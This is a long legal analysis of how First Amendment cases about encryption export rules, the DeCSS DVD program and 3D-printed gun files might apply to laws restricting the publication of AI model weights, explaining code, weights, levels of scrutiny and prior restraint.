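# Encryption, DVD and 3D-printed gun cases as precedents for regulating AI model weights

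## What model weights are and what a court asks about a law restricting code

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and a computer needs them to run the model. Some AI developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them private. Lawmakers who want to forbid publication or require a licence for it must consider the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech" and which courts also apply to the states. It is unsettled whether the amendment covers a file of numbers. The closest guidance comes from three groups of cases about computer code, spread over thirty years. They concern encryption software, a program that unlocks DVDs, and files for making guns on a 3D printer.

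### Source code, object code and weights

Source code is a program in the form people write and read, using a programming language. One example is microgpt, a very small language model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in Python. Near the top of an annotated copy, *Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy*, one line reads "import random", followed by a note that the program will use randomness for "shuffling the dataset and sampling tokens during generation". The computer runs "import random" and ignores the note, which is there only for human readers.

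Object code is the form of a program that a computer can run, a string of 1s and 0s. A program called a compiler usually produces it from the source code. On the Intel-type processors in many desktop computers, for instance, the digits 11000011 make the processor leave the routine it is running and return to the point it came from. Judges have differed over how readable object code is to people. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, treated it as meant for computers and not for humans in a gun-file case, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, treated readability as a matter of degree in the DVD case, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). It said that experienced programmers can and often do read object code, though most people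 would find it close to impossible, and that many kinds of source code are easier to read.

Model weights are numbers set by training rather than written by a person. Karpathy trained microgpt on 32,033 first names, which produced 4,192 weights. *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), a class exercise built around the program, offers them as a download separate from the code. One weight might be 0.27 and another −1.3. The weights start as random values. The program works through the names, predicts each next letter, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the correct letter more likely.

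Running the trained model is arithmetic. If a user types "m", the program turns the letter into a short list of numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed order, and produces a score for every letter that could come next. It picks one of those letters, partly by chance, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the name is complete. In a single step, the program might multiply each input by its weight and add the results, so changing a weight changes the outcome. For example, inputs of 2 and 1 with weights of 0.8 and −0.3 give 1.3, but if the second weight is 0.3, they give 1.9.

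Large models work the same way at a larger scale. Willison (2023), in *13 items tagged “andrejkarpathy”*, reports Karpathy's calculation that the 70 billion weights in Meta's Llama 70B, at two bytes each, make a 140-gigabyte file. Such a file ordinarily contains no instructions, so a separate program has to read the numbers and do the multiplying. But the program is of little use without the numbers, and Karpathy's couple of hundred lines of Python would produce place names instead of first names if he had trained the model on a list of towns.

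### Publishing, serving and guarding weights

An open-weight release makes the numbers themselves public, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes the consequences in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, to teach it a new language or remove its safeguards. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than building a model from scratch. The developer cannot take the weights back. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose design prevents any one party from controlling it. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which keeps their data private and means the developer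 sees little of what they do.

A developer that serves a model instead of releasing it keeps the weights on computers it controls. Customers send questions and receive answers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software connect to the model. They never receive the weights. Some still get around the safeguards, but the developer can watch for misuse and cut off accounts. Other arrangements fall between serving and public release, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers.

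A developer can also keep a model entirely in-house. Its weights are then secret, as they are when millions of people use a model through a website. A law requiring developers to protect weights from theft could therefore apply in both situations, whereas a ban on open-weight release affects a developer only when it wants to publish the weights.

### What a court asks, and in what order

A court has to decide whether the First Amendment applies to the activity. Lawyers call this question coverage, as distinct from protection, which is whether the First Amendment bars a particular law from restricting a covered activity. The Third Circuit quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who says that an act covered by a right is only entitled to consideration in light of the reasons for the right, and that the claim may still fail. Most regulated activity is not covered. A speed limit, for example,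 raises no free speech question, so a court will uphold it if it is a rational way of pursuing a legitimate aim. Anyone who says that conduct is expressive has to show that the First Amendment applies to it. If a developer cannot show this, the court does not go on to consider protection.

If the First Amendment covers the activity, the court asks whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A law is content-neutral if neither its application nor its purpose depends on the message conveyed. A limit on concert volume, for example, applies to every song alike. In 2001 the Second Circuit could treat the government's purpose as controlling. The Supreme Court made the test stricter in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), holding that a law that sorts speech by subject or message on its face is content-based even if the motive behind it is innocent. Code is hard to classify this way because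 the same text may both teach a programmer how to open a digital lock and make a computer open it, so a law that bans the code for its effect also keeps programmers from learning from it.

The level of scrutiny, meaning how hard the court tests the law, depends on whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to pursue it by the least restrictive means available. Few laws survive this test. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, for which courts usually start with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968).

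David O'Brien burned his draft registration card on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse in March 1966, in front of a crowd that included FBI agents, to persuade others to oppose the war. He was open about it at his trial. A 1965 amendment to the draft law had made it a crime knowingly to destroy such a card. The Court reasoned that where an act combines speech with something other than speech, a strong enough interest in regulating the non-speech part can justify an incidental limit on expression. A law of that kind is valid if it meets four conditions:

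1. It is within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing free expression.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to the interest.

The Court upheld the draft-card law. Congress has the power to raise armies, and the cards had practical uses, such as proving that a man had registered, helping him deal with his draft board and reminding him to report a change of address. The Court also refused to strike the law down on the theory that members of Congress had wanted to silence protesters. It assumed that burning the card was expressive enough to bring the First Amendment into play, but O'Brien still lost, which shows that the Amendment can cover an activity without protecting it.

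Later decisions loosened the fourth condition. The Second Circuit now requires that a content-neutral law not "burden substantially more speech than is necessary" to serve the government's interest. A legislature does not have to find the narrowest law that would work, so a ban on releasing model weights would not fail merely because a milder measure was available.

### Laws that require permission first

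A law may also be a prior restraint, which is a rule or order that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. A licence requirement is the standard example. Courts apply a heavy presumption against prior restraints but do not forbid them outright. The leading case on how a licensing scheme can survive a constitutional challenge is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

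Maryland required exhibitors to submit every film to a state board of censors. Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have licensed the film. The Supreme Court let him challenge the whole scheme even though he had not applied for a licence, and it reversed his conviction. Justice William Brennan wrote for the Court that because a censor's business is to censor, a board is likely to care less about free expression than a judge would, and that if going to court is slow or expensive, the board's refusal becomes final in practice. Maryland's appeals court had overturned the board in every reported case. The only exhibitor whose wait was on record had waited four months for a first court ruling and six for final vindication.

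*Freedman* therefore requires the censor to prove that the film is unprotected. Within a brief period fixed in advance, the censor must either issue the licence or go to court to stop the showing. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed time that allows a sound decision. The courts must reach a final judgment promptly. Maryland's statute provided none of these safeguards. The exhibitor had to bring the lawsuit, the ban stayed in force however long the case took, and nothing guaranteed a quick ruling.

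The board judged films by what they showed, whether obscenity or the encouragement of crime. An official who decides on a licence by testing what a model can do is making a different kind of judgement, so the *Freedman* safeguards may not all apply.

### How far a ruling reaches

Federal appeals courts sit in regional circuits. A circuit's published ruling binds the federal trial courts (district courts) in its region and later panels of the circuit's own judges, until the full circuit court or the Supreme Court changes it. Elsewhere it can only persuade. In the gun-file litigation, for example, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, wanted the case back from New Jersey. The Third Circuit declined to make the trial court return it, citing a 1900 Supreme Court statement that courtesy between courts "persuades; but it does not command".

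Two weeks after the Third Circuit's decision on the gun files, a federal district court in Florida found the Third Circuit's approach persuasive, although the decision doesn't bind courts there, and denied a challenger temporary relief. Defense Distributed, the company behind the gun files, describes the Florida ruling in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to take its case.

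The Supreme Court often takes a case when circuits disagree, as it did in the draft-card case, and Defense Distributed argues that they now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), but the Court asked for a response on 24 September, and the state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. The docket showed the petition still pending on 2 December 2026. If the Court declines the case, the Third Circuit's ruling will stand within its region, but that would not mean the Court agreed with either side.

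How a case ended matters as much as which court heard it, because several of the code cases stopped early.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, withdrew its 1999 encryption ruling in *Bernstein* pending a rehearing that never took place, so the vacated opinion is not binding. Other judges may still adopt its reasoning, which the Third Circuit called "illuminating".

A remand sends a case back to a lower court for more work. What the appeals court has already decided still counts, but the questions it didn't decide stay open. In the other encryption case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit remanded because the government had amended its export rules in the meantime. The trial court first had to work out whether Junger could still challenge the rules on their face, so the Sixth Circuit never decided whether they were constitutional.

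A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that keeps things as they are until trial. Before granting one, a judge concludes that the challenger will probably win and weighs the harm of waiting. The full evidence may later show that the prediction was wrong, and a refusal is just as provisional.

When deciding whether to dismiss a case on the pleadings, a court takes the facts in the complaint as true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, without a trial or evidence. The gun-file case ended in this kind of dismissal. The Third Circuit held that the complaint did not explain what the files were or what they expressed, and the plaintiffs had turned down a chance to add detail. They cannot simply bring the same claim again. The court's legal test is binding in its region, but the judges did not find that gun design files are outside the First Amendment, and they expressly left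 the particular properties of those files unexamined.

### Three positions on code

These cases produced three positions. The first is that code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People associate this view with *Bernstein* and *Junger*, though the *Junger* judges would still have weighed what code does when applying intermediate scrutiny. The second, from *Corley*, is that code is speech but the government may regulate it for what it does. The third, from the gun-file ruling, is that the First Amendment covers code only when the person invoking it shows that the use in question is expressive. Defense Distributed describes the dispute as being about whether a court should consider what code can do before deciding if the First Amendment covers it, or only afterwards, when testing the government's reasons for the law.

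## The view that code is speech: the encryption export cases

The argument that code is speech reached the appeals courts through disputes over export controls. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classed it as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. Three people who wanted to distribute encryption code sued: Philip Karn, an engineer; Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician; and Peter Junger, a law professor. Karn lost, but Bernstein and Junger each persuaded an appeals court that source code is expression, though neither obtained a lasting ruling against the export rules.

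### The export rules

The State Department first controlled encryption exports under its arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose export office also administers today's controls on AI technology. The government restricted exports because it wanted to keep intercepting foreign communications. A State Department official told the courts that the spread of encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets, terrorists and drug smugglers hide what they were saying.

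The Commerce rules defined "export" broadly. Someone who put encryption software on a website that people abroad could reach was exporting it, unless they took adequate precautions against downloads from abroad. Letting a foreign national inside the United States look at software could also count as an export. Commerce exempted most software that was already public, came out of basic research or was available from foreign suppliers, but not encryption software. The licence requirement applied to almost all destinations, as Fromer (2001) notes in *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*.

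Anyone could send a printed book of encryption source code abroad without a licence, while the same code on a floppy disk needed one. The government still reserved the right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan into a computer.

### Karn's book and disk

Karn's case arose because the State Department treated printed and electronic source code differently. In February 1994 Karn asked the department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with encryption source code printed in it. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its control, so a reader abroad could buy it and type in the code. In March Karn asked about a disk containing encryption source code. The department classed the disk as a defence article, and in June 1995 it rejected his final appeal (U.S. Department of State, 1995).

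Karn sued, and in March 1996 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. Judge Charles Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment extended to the source code and the explanatory comments on the disk. He found the restriction content-neutral because the government was restricting the disk to keep foreigners from using it to encrypt their messages, and had no objection to any idea the code or comments expressed. He then applied the test from *O'Brien*, the draft-card case, and upheld the restriction. He would not second-guess the President's judgement that the spread of encryption threatened national security.

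After control of encryption exports passed to the Commerce Department, the appeals court sent the case back to the district court in 1997 and never ruled on Karn's First Amendment claim.

### Bernstein and Snuffle

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a program built around a one-way hash function, which turns any input into a short output from which nobody can practically work out the input. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which Bernstein thought absurd because a programmer can make a cipher out of a hash function. In simplified form, the sender hashes a secret key to get a number, say 5, adds it to the number that stands for a letter, say 8, and transmits 13. A receiver with the same key computes the same 5 and subtracts it to recover the 8, which an eavesdropper without the key can't do.

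Bernstein described the method in an academic paper, in C source code, and in English instructions that restated the code almost line by line. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them, and it said he needed one for all three. The department did not say that the rules excluded the paper until after he sued in February 1995.

The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, the first such ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She struck down the State Department's licensing scheme that December and the Commerce Department's in August 1997. She also ordered Commerce to stop enforcing its rules against Bernstein and anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish the program, but put that order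 on hold while the government appealed.

### Why the panel treated source code as expression

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, began by considering whether he could challenge the licensing scheme as a whole without first applying for a licence. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision about permits for newspaper racks, he could if the scheme gave officials wide power to favour some speakers over others and was closely enough connected to expression.

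The export rules easily met the first condition, because Commerce could refuse a licence whenever an export might not be "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and officials had no more specific guidance. The second depended on what source code is. Fletcher reasoned that programmers write it for people to read, and that a computer can't use it until someone has compiled it. Cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs, because English is too imprecise for the details that decide whether a cipher is secure. Publishing the code also allows a form of peer review, since colleagues can compile it and try to break the result.

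The panel took an example from Harold Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT. Knowing the definition of a square root isn't enough to find one, but an ancient method works: guess, divide the number by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat. For the square root of 2, which is about 1.414, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5 and then to about 1.417. Abelson wrote this method as a short program. A reader who knows the programming language can learn from it how to find a square root, and a computer can run it.

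The government barely disputed that cryptographers use source code to express ideas. It argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without telling the user anything, and said the rules targeted only that function. Fletcher answered that source code has to be compiled before it can control anything. She also argued more broadly that "one drop" of functionality can't remove all constitutional protection. In a footnote, she added that on the government's theory the Supreme Court would have started its draft-card decision by asking whether the flames had kept O'Brien warm. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government unchecked power to license speaking.

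The panel relied heavily on statements Bernstein had filed from cryptographers and programmers about how they used source code, which the government offered nothing to rebut. It expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle involved none and nobody had submitted evidence of object code's expressive uses in cryptography. Fletcher also wrote that much software is surely not expressive. A developer who relied on her reasoning to defend publishing model weights would need comparable evidence about how researchers use weights to exchange ideas.

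Even so, the panel affirmed a judgment that also covered object code and encryption devices. It thought the government would have controlled these even if it could not license source code. But the rules treated all three together, and the judges refused to rewrite them line by line to save the valid parts.

### Why the licensing scheme failed

Once source code counted as expression, the licence requirement was a prior restraint, and Fletcher tested it against the safeguards from *Freedman*, the film-censorship case. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but no deadline applied after a referral. An applicant who was refused could appeal within the department, which had to answer only "within a reasonable time", and the rules barred any appeal to a court. The scheme therefore failed on both time limits and judicial review. The panel did not need to decide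 whether the government also had to bring the lawsuit.

All three judges, including the dissenter, agreed that the purpose of a licensing scheme is irrelevant to whether it is a prior restraint. In *Karn*, by contrast, the government's purpose had led Richey to call the rule content-neutral and apply a milder test.

The panel did not decide whether the rules were content-based or content-neutral, and it did not consider whether a threat to national security could justify the restraint. Supreme Court justices have suggested that such a restraint is permissible if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, but the government had not argued that Snuffle met that standard. A licensing law with definite criteria, firm deadlines and prompt court review would have avoided the defects on which the panel relied. But Fletcher warned that if the government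 was trying to stop the flow of scientific ideas, rather than of encryption products, its efforts would strike "deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

### The concurrence and the dissent

Judge Myron Bright cast the second vote and was less certain than Fletcher. He joined the opinion because programmers communicate with one another in source code, but he saw merit in the dissent's point that the code also controls computers and "in that regard does not command protection". He suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

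Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, accepted that Bernstein himself used source code to convey ideas, but thought this exceptional. He believed that most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages private, not to discuss the code, and that few could say what a given line does. In his view, source code is the material from which programmers build an encryption machine, and compiling it takes only a few keystrokes. He therefore considered exporting it to be conduct that people do not commonly associate with expression, unlike picketing or handing out leaflets.

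Nelson also argued that the government did not seem to be trying to silence anyone, because the rules covered hardware as well as software and let scholars publish code in print. But Bernstein's lawyers argued that if foreigners could get the code from a book, licensing the electronic version did little for national security.

Nelson would still have let Bernstein argue that the First Amendment protected his own publications, but objected to letting one academic have the whole scheme struck down on behalf of everyone who exported encryption code. Fletcher replied that Nelson had no evidence for his claim about how people mostly use source code. She was right on the record before the panel, but a government with better evidence could still answer her objection.

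### How the case ended

The records show that a change in the rules ended the appeal, but the case itself went on for another three years. Some accounts say instead that the parties settled, and others that the rule change made the case moot.

On 30 September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's eligible active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the court withdrew the May opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The licensing rules had stayed in force throughout, so Bernstein's victory never freed anyone from them.

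Commerce relaxed the rules on 14 January 2000, before the rehearing could take place. People could now post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they sent the government the web address or a copy. In March Bernstein asked the Ninth Circuit to return the case to Patel so that she could examine the new rules, according to an index of the filings kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The court did so on 11 April.

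Bernstein considered the new rules still too burdensome and filed a revised complaint in January 2002. At a hearing that October, the government's lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, said that officials did not want researchers at conferences to e-mail them whenever they changed an algorithm, and that commercial book publishers needed no licence. In July 2003 Patel granted the government summary judgment without deciding whether the 2000 rules were constitutional. She ruled that Bernstein lacked standing because he had not shown that the rules threatened him with a concrete injury. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes her as relying on Coppolino's "repeated assurances" and saying that Bernstein could return if a concrete threat of enforcement arose.

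Those assurances probably explain the talk of a settlement. McCullagh (2003), reporting for CNET, also linked the dismissal to them. But Patel ended the case by ruling against Bernstein, not by approving a settlement.

A law blog post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), accused the government of easing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The government denied this about the 1996 transfer to Commerce, pointing out in its brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, that the President had announced the transfer three weeks before Patel's December ruling. The timing supports the government on the transfer, but it fits the accusation better in 2000, when Commerce relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

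### Junger and the musical score

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work, and he worried that the export rules might stop him from admitting foreign students to the class. The Commerce Department told him that four of his programs needed a licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, including its encryption code, without a licence, but he would need one for an electronic copy if it contained any of the listed software.

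In 1998 the trial judge, James Gwin, ruled for the government. He found encryption source code "inherently functional" and wrote that people overwhelmingly export it to transfer a capability rather than to communicate ideas. Nelson relied on this ruling in his *Bernstein* dissent.

The Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed Gwin on 4 April 2000. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate with one another. The First Amendment covers music. Programmers likewise prefer source code for explaining programs to one another, so the court did not think it mattered that most of the public can't understand it. The court held that source code is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas ..." and that the First Amendment therefore protects it.

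The comparison answers the objection that too few people understand code, but it accounts less well for what code does. A musician normally has to read a score before anyone hears the music, whereas a person can compile and run a program without understanding it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr criticised the court's test as too easy to pass, since almost any object can convey information about itself.

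The court used "protects" to mean that the First Amendment covers code, since it had not yet decided whether the export rules were valid. It said intermediate scrutiny should apply, which would require the government to show that the harms it feared were real and that its rules would directly and materially reduce them. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free expression, but found that the record did not settle whether it did so here. They sent the case back for Gwin to consider the relaxed rules, and no ruling on those rules followed.

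The ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* quotes Junger's lawyer as saying that no federal appeals court had previously extended the First Amendment to programming languages. A Ninth Circuit panel had reached much the same conclusion about source code in *Bernstein* eleven months earlier, but the court had since withdrawn that opinion.

### When a court should consider what code does

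People who hold that code is speech accept that encryption code also performs a function, encrypting data, but they think a court should consider that function only when weighing the government's reasons for a restriction. The Sixth Circuit took this approach in *Junger*, and the Third Circuit rejected it in the gun-file case.

The order matters because it determines what the government has to prove. If code's function takes it outside the First Amendment, the government needs only a rational reason for restricting it. It could forbid Junger to post his four programs without showing that the ban would keep encryption from any foreign spy. If the First Amendment applies, the government has to explain what the ban achieves when anyone can mail the same code abroad in a book. It might have a good answer, such as that few people would bother to type in a long program correctly, but a judge would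 test that answer against evidence.

On this view the government can still control dangerous code, because its interest in restricting a program grows with the harm the program can do. In *Karn*, Judge Richey took the approach this position recommends, as the Supreme Court had in *O'Brien*. He first assumed that the code was speech, then asked whether the government's interest justified the restriction, and still upheld it.

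But *Karn* also shows that the weighing may help a publisher very little. If judges defer to the executive whenever it invokes national security, coverage gives the publisher little more than a hearing. In these cases, coverage made the most practical difference to licensing. Fletcher could demand deadlines and access to a court without deciding how dangerous encryption was. If source code had been mere conduct, the First Amendment would not have required either.

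## The view that code may be regulated for what it does: the DVD case

The encryption cases did not settle how far the government may restrict code once a court accepts that it is speech. The Second Circuit partly answered this question in *Corley*, the DVD case, in November 2001. It agreed that programs are speech, in object code as well as source code. But it upheld an order barring a magazine from posting a program, because the law regulated the program only for what it made a computer do. The D.C. Circuit followed this reasoning in 2022 when it considered the same statute. By then the Supreme Court had changed the content-neutrality test that the Second Circuit had relied on.

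### The lock, the program and the magazine

Film studios hesitated to sell films in digital form because people can copy a digital file without losing quality. In 1996 electronics and computer companies helped them develop the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts the film on a DVD. A player needs secret keys to decrypt it. The studios licensed the keys to manufacturers, who had to keep them confidential and build players that would show a film but not copy it.

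Congress added legal protection for digital locks in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). One provision forbids circumventing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Another forbids trafficking in tools for doing so, which includes offering them to the public, so a publisher can break the law without circumventing a lock. This second provision covers a tool if it was designed primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the person offering it markets it for circumvention.

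In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to take apart a licensed software player and extract its keys. He was apparently trying to build a DVD player for Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player, but the program he wrote, DeCSS, ran on Windows. A user put a DVD in the drive and clicked an icon to get an unencrypted copy of the film. Free compression software made the file small enough to send over the internet, although a transfer took between three minutes and six hours even on a fast university network.

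Johansen posted only the object code, but source code versions soon followed. Eric Corley, publisher of the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, published an article about DeCSS on its website that November, with both forms of the code at the end. He testified that his readers expected to see the evidence, and that leaving the code out would have been like "printing a story about a picture and not printing the picture".

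Eight studios sued in January 2000. After a trial without a jury, Judge Lewis Kaplan of the federal district court in Manhattan ordered Corley and his company not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to sites that carried it.

### Why both kinds of code counted as speech

Judge Jon Newman, writing for the Second Circuit, first rejected the idea that code is too obscure to be speech. A novel written in 1s and 0s would still be a novel, even though few people could read it, just as few can read Sanskrit. Most programs are instructions, however, and Newman reasoned that instructions are speech when they convey information to a person. A recipe is still speech even though the cook needs an oven to follow it. Similarly, a programmer can learn from reading a program, whatever else the program does when it runs.

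This went further than *Bernstein*, which had left object code open. Newman had undisputed evidence that experienced programmers read it.

He also replied to the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who had criticized *Junger* by pointing out that handing someone a padlock is a good way to show how it works, although a padlock isn't speech. Newman answered that code, unlike a padlock, uses a notation that people can understand. He accepted that the First Amendment might cover most programs under his test, but he thought this followed from how much programs can convey and was no reason to exclude them.

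### The trading program and the three audiences

Fourteen months earlier, the same court had held that one program's output was not speech. Newman had to explain why that ruling did not defeat Corley's claim.

The program was Recurrence, which Anthony Vartuli's company AVCO sold to traders of currency futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a currency later at a price fixed now. It used live market prices to generate buy and sell signals. One version cost $4,500. In its advertisements, AVCO told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing" and claimed that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704. That figure came from simulated trades, and people who traded on the signals lost substantial sums. The federal regulator of futures markets sued AVCO for fraud and for failing to register as a trading advisor. Vartuli argued that requiring him to register before publishing the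 program was a prior restraint.

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), Judge Robert Sack rejected that defence. Recurrence displayed words, but AVCO had sold it as an automatic system whose customers would obey without thinking. Sack compared the signals to "an audible command to a machine to start or to stop". In his view they served none of the purposes for which the law protects speech, such as the pursuit of truth or personal autonomy. He considered it irrelevant that a person carried out the trades, when AVCO could have wired the program to a broker.

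The ruling was narrower than this comparison suggests. Sack acknowledged that some buyers doubtless treated the signals as advice, and said that for them the signals may well have been speech. He told the trial court to limit the injunction to automatic trading systems, so that it would not stop AVCO from publishing the program as a commentary on the markets, for example. He also warned against applying the ruling to every instruction, since doctors and religious leaders give instructions too. The third judge on the panel did not join this part of the opinion.

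A year earlier, in *Taucher v. Born* (1999), the federal district court in Washington had ruled for publishers of trading manuals, newsletters, websites and software who objected to the same registration requirement. Sack's reasoning depended on how AVCO had marketed its product, so it does not rule out that result.

Newman read *Vartuli* as describing two ways a programmer may communicate through code. The First Amendment never protects communication with a computer, and it only sometimes protects communication with the program's user. The *Vartuli* court had not considered communication with another programmer. A programmer could use DeCSS to show other programmers how to decrypt a DVD, and this was enough for the First Amendment to cover it.

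The same file can serve all three audiences. Someone who clicked the DeCSS icon learned nothing about encryption, while a cryptographer who read the source code might have learned a good deal. Newman did not ask how many of Corley's readers were in each group. The Third Circuit later read this part of *Corley* as support for its view that First Amendment coverage depends on how people use code. Newman had used the distinction only to show that *Vartuli* did not exclude all programs. He addressed the effect of DeCSS on a computer in the next stage of his analysis.

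### From function to intermediate scrutiny

At that stage, the court had to decide whether the law was content-based. Corley argued that it was, because it singled out scientific expression about how to get around CSS.

Newman disagreed. He distinguished between the information a person could get by reading DeCSS and the program's capacity to make a computer decrypt a DVD, and held that this capacity "is not speech within the meaning of the First Amendment". The DMCA applied to the program only because of this capacity, and would have applied even if nobody could read the code. The government could therefore justify the ban without referring to the information in the code. Under the Supreme Court's test at the time, this made the law content-neutral, so intermediate scrutiny applied.

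Newman compared the ban to one on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them. The comparison understates the difficulty, because a slogan can be removed without changing how the key works, whereas the lines of DeCSS that inform a programmer also decrypt the film. Newman recognised this when he considered the burden on speech, noting that Corley had suggested no way to stop the program's instant worldwide distribution that would restrict its speech component less. But intermediate scrutiny does not require speech and function to be separable. In *O'Brien*, burning the draft card was both the protest and the destruction of the card.

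Newman held that the posting ban passed the test. He found the interest in preventing unauthorised access to copyrighted films "unquestionably substantial" and unrelated to suppressing expression. Congress could have relied on punishing the people who broke into the films, but a content-neutral law does not have to be the least restrictive option. The law professors Yochai Benkler and Lawrence Lessig had pointed to a 1992 statute that required digital audio recorders to allow a first copy but block copies of that copy. Newman replied that Corley had offered no evidence that anything similar would work for DVDs on the internet. He also upheld the order against linking.

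The evidence of harm was not very strong. Kaplan had only indirect evidence that DeCSS had increased piracy, such as a sharp rise in advertisements for pirated DVDs after its release. Corley's experts testified that CSS did not prevent copying, because an exact copy of an encrypted disc plays normally, and the studios' experts did not clearly explain what did prevent it. Newman relied on a finding, which Corley had not rebutted, that something in the studios' system made it hard to turn a DVD into a file small enough to send and that DeCSS was the best way around it.

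Hundreds of other websites had posted DeCSS. Kaplan knew that it remained widely available, but he expected his order to serve as a warning to others. The industry body that licensed CSS also sued in California under trade secret law, and the courts there eventually gave more weight to how far the program had spread. A California appeals court at first refused on First Amendment grounds to allow an order against posting DeCSS, and Newman declined to follow that decision. The California Supreme Court reversed it in 2003, holding that such an order was content-neutral. But in 2004 the appeals court lifted the order because the licensing body had not shown that the information was still secret when the defendant posted it. The DMCA has no secrecy requirement, so a publisher can violate it by posting a program that anyone can already find.

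### Whether it matters that a person must run the program

Corley mainly objected that code does nothing until somebody uses it. He compared it to a blueprint or a recipe, and computer scientists supporting him called it "as passive as a cake recipe".

Newman answered that a recipe produces nothing unless a person understands it, decides to follow it and does the cooking. But code can produce its result when someone clicks a mouse, even if that person understands none of the code. *Vartuli* had similarly treated the customers who followed Recurrence's instructions.

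He then quoted a long passage from Kaplan, who had answered the objection differently. Kaplan agreed with a critic that a program's "functionality" is a stand-in for the harm it may cause, and that the harm depends on someone choosing to run it. But he thought the connection between the program and the harm was close enough in this case. Many people will bypass a security measure if they can, some just for fun, so he found it reasonable to assume that someone would use any such program once it was public. A copyright owner could once trace pirated books to a printing press and shut it down. By contrast, everyone who received DeCSS could copy films and pass on both the films and the program, so piracy could grow exponentially.

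Newman's answer would support more regulation than Kaplan's, because it applies to almost any program that runs, including a pocket calculator's. Kaplan's depends on how likely people are to misuse the program and whether the authorities could still stop them afterwards. He also limited it to "this context". A publisher could accept Kaplan's reasoning and still argue that its own files are less dangerous because misusing them takes effort or skill. Defense Distributed, for example, says that nobody can make a gun from its files without additional software, equipment, materials and human judgement.

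Newman's distinction between code and recipes has also become harder to maintain. In a footnote, he mentioned early programs that could turn an English description into source code and predicted that computers would increasingly be able to carry out instructions written for people. AI models now do this routinely. Someone can paste a plain-English account of a decryption method into a model and get a working program without understanding either. Yet Newman considered prose instructions for writing a program "clearly protected". A court can still distinguish the English account from DeCSS by asking what the law is meant to prevent, but it can no longer assume that the account has no effect until a person understands it.

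### The objection that the law singles out what code says

You have to know what a program contains to tell whether the DMCA bans it. Posting a program that shows how to decrypt CSS is illegal, while posting one that shows how to sort a list is not, so the law seems to distinguish programs by subject. On this basis, lawyers from the EFF, the digital rights group, argued to the D.C. Circuit in an *appellants' reply brief* (2022) that the statute is content-based and fails strict scrutiny.

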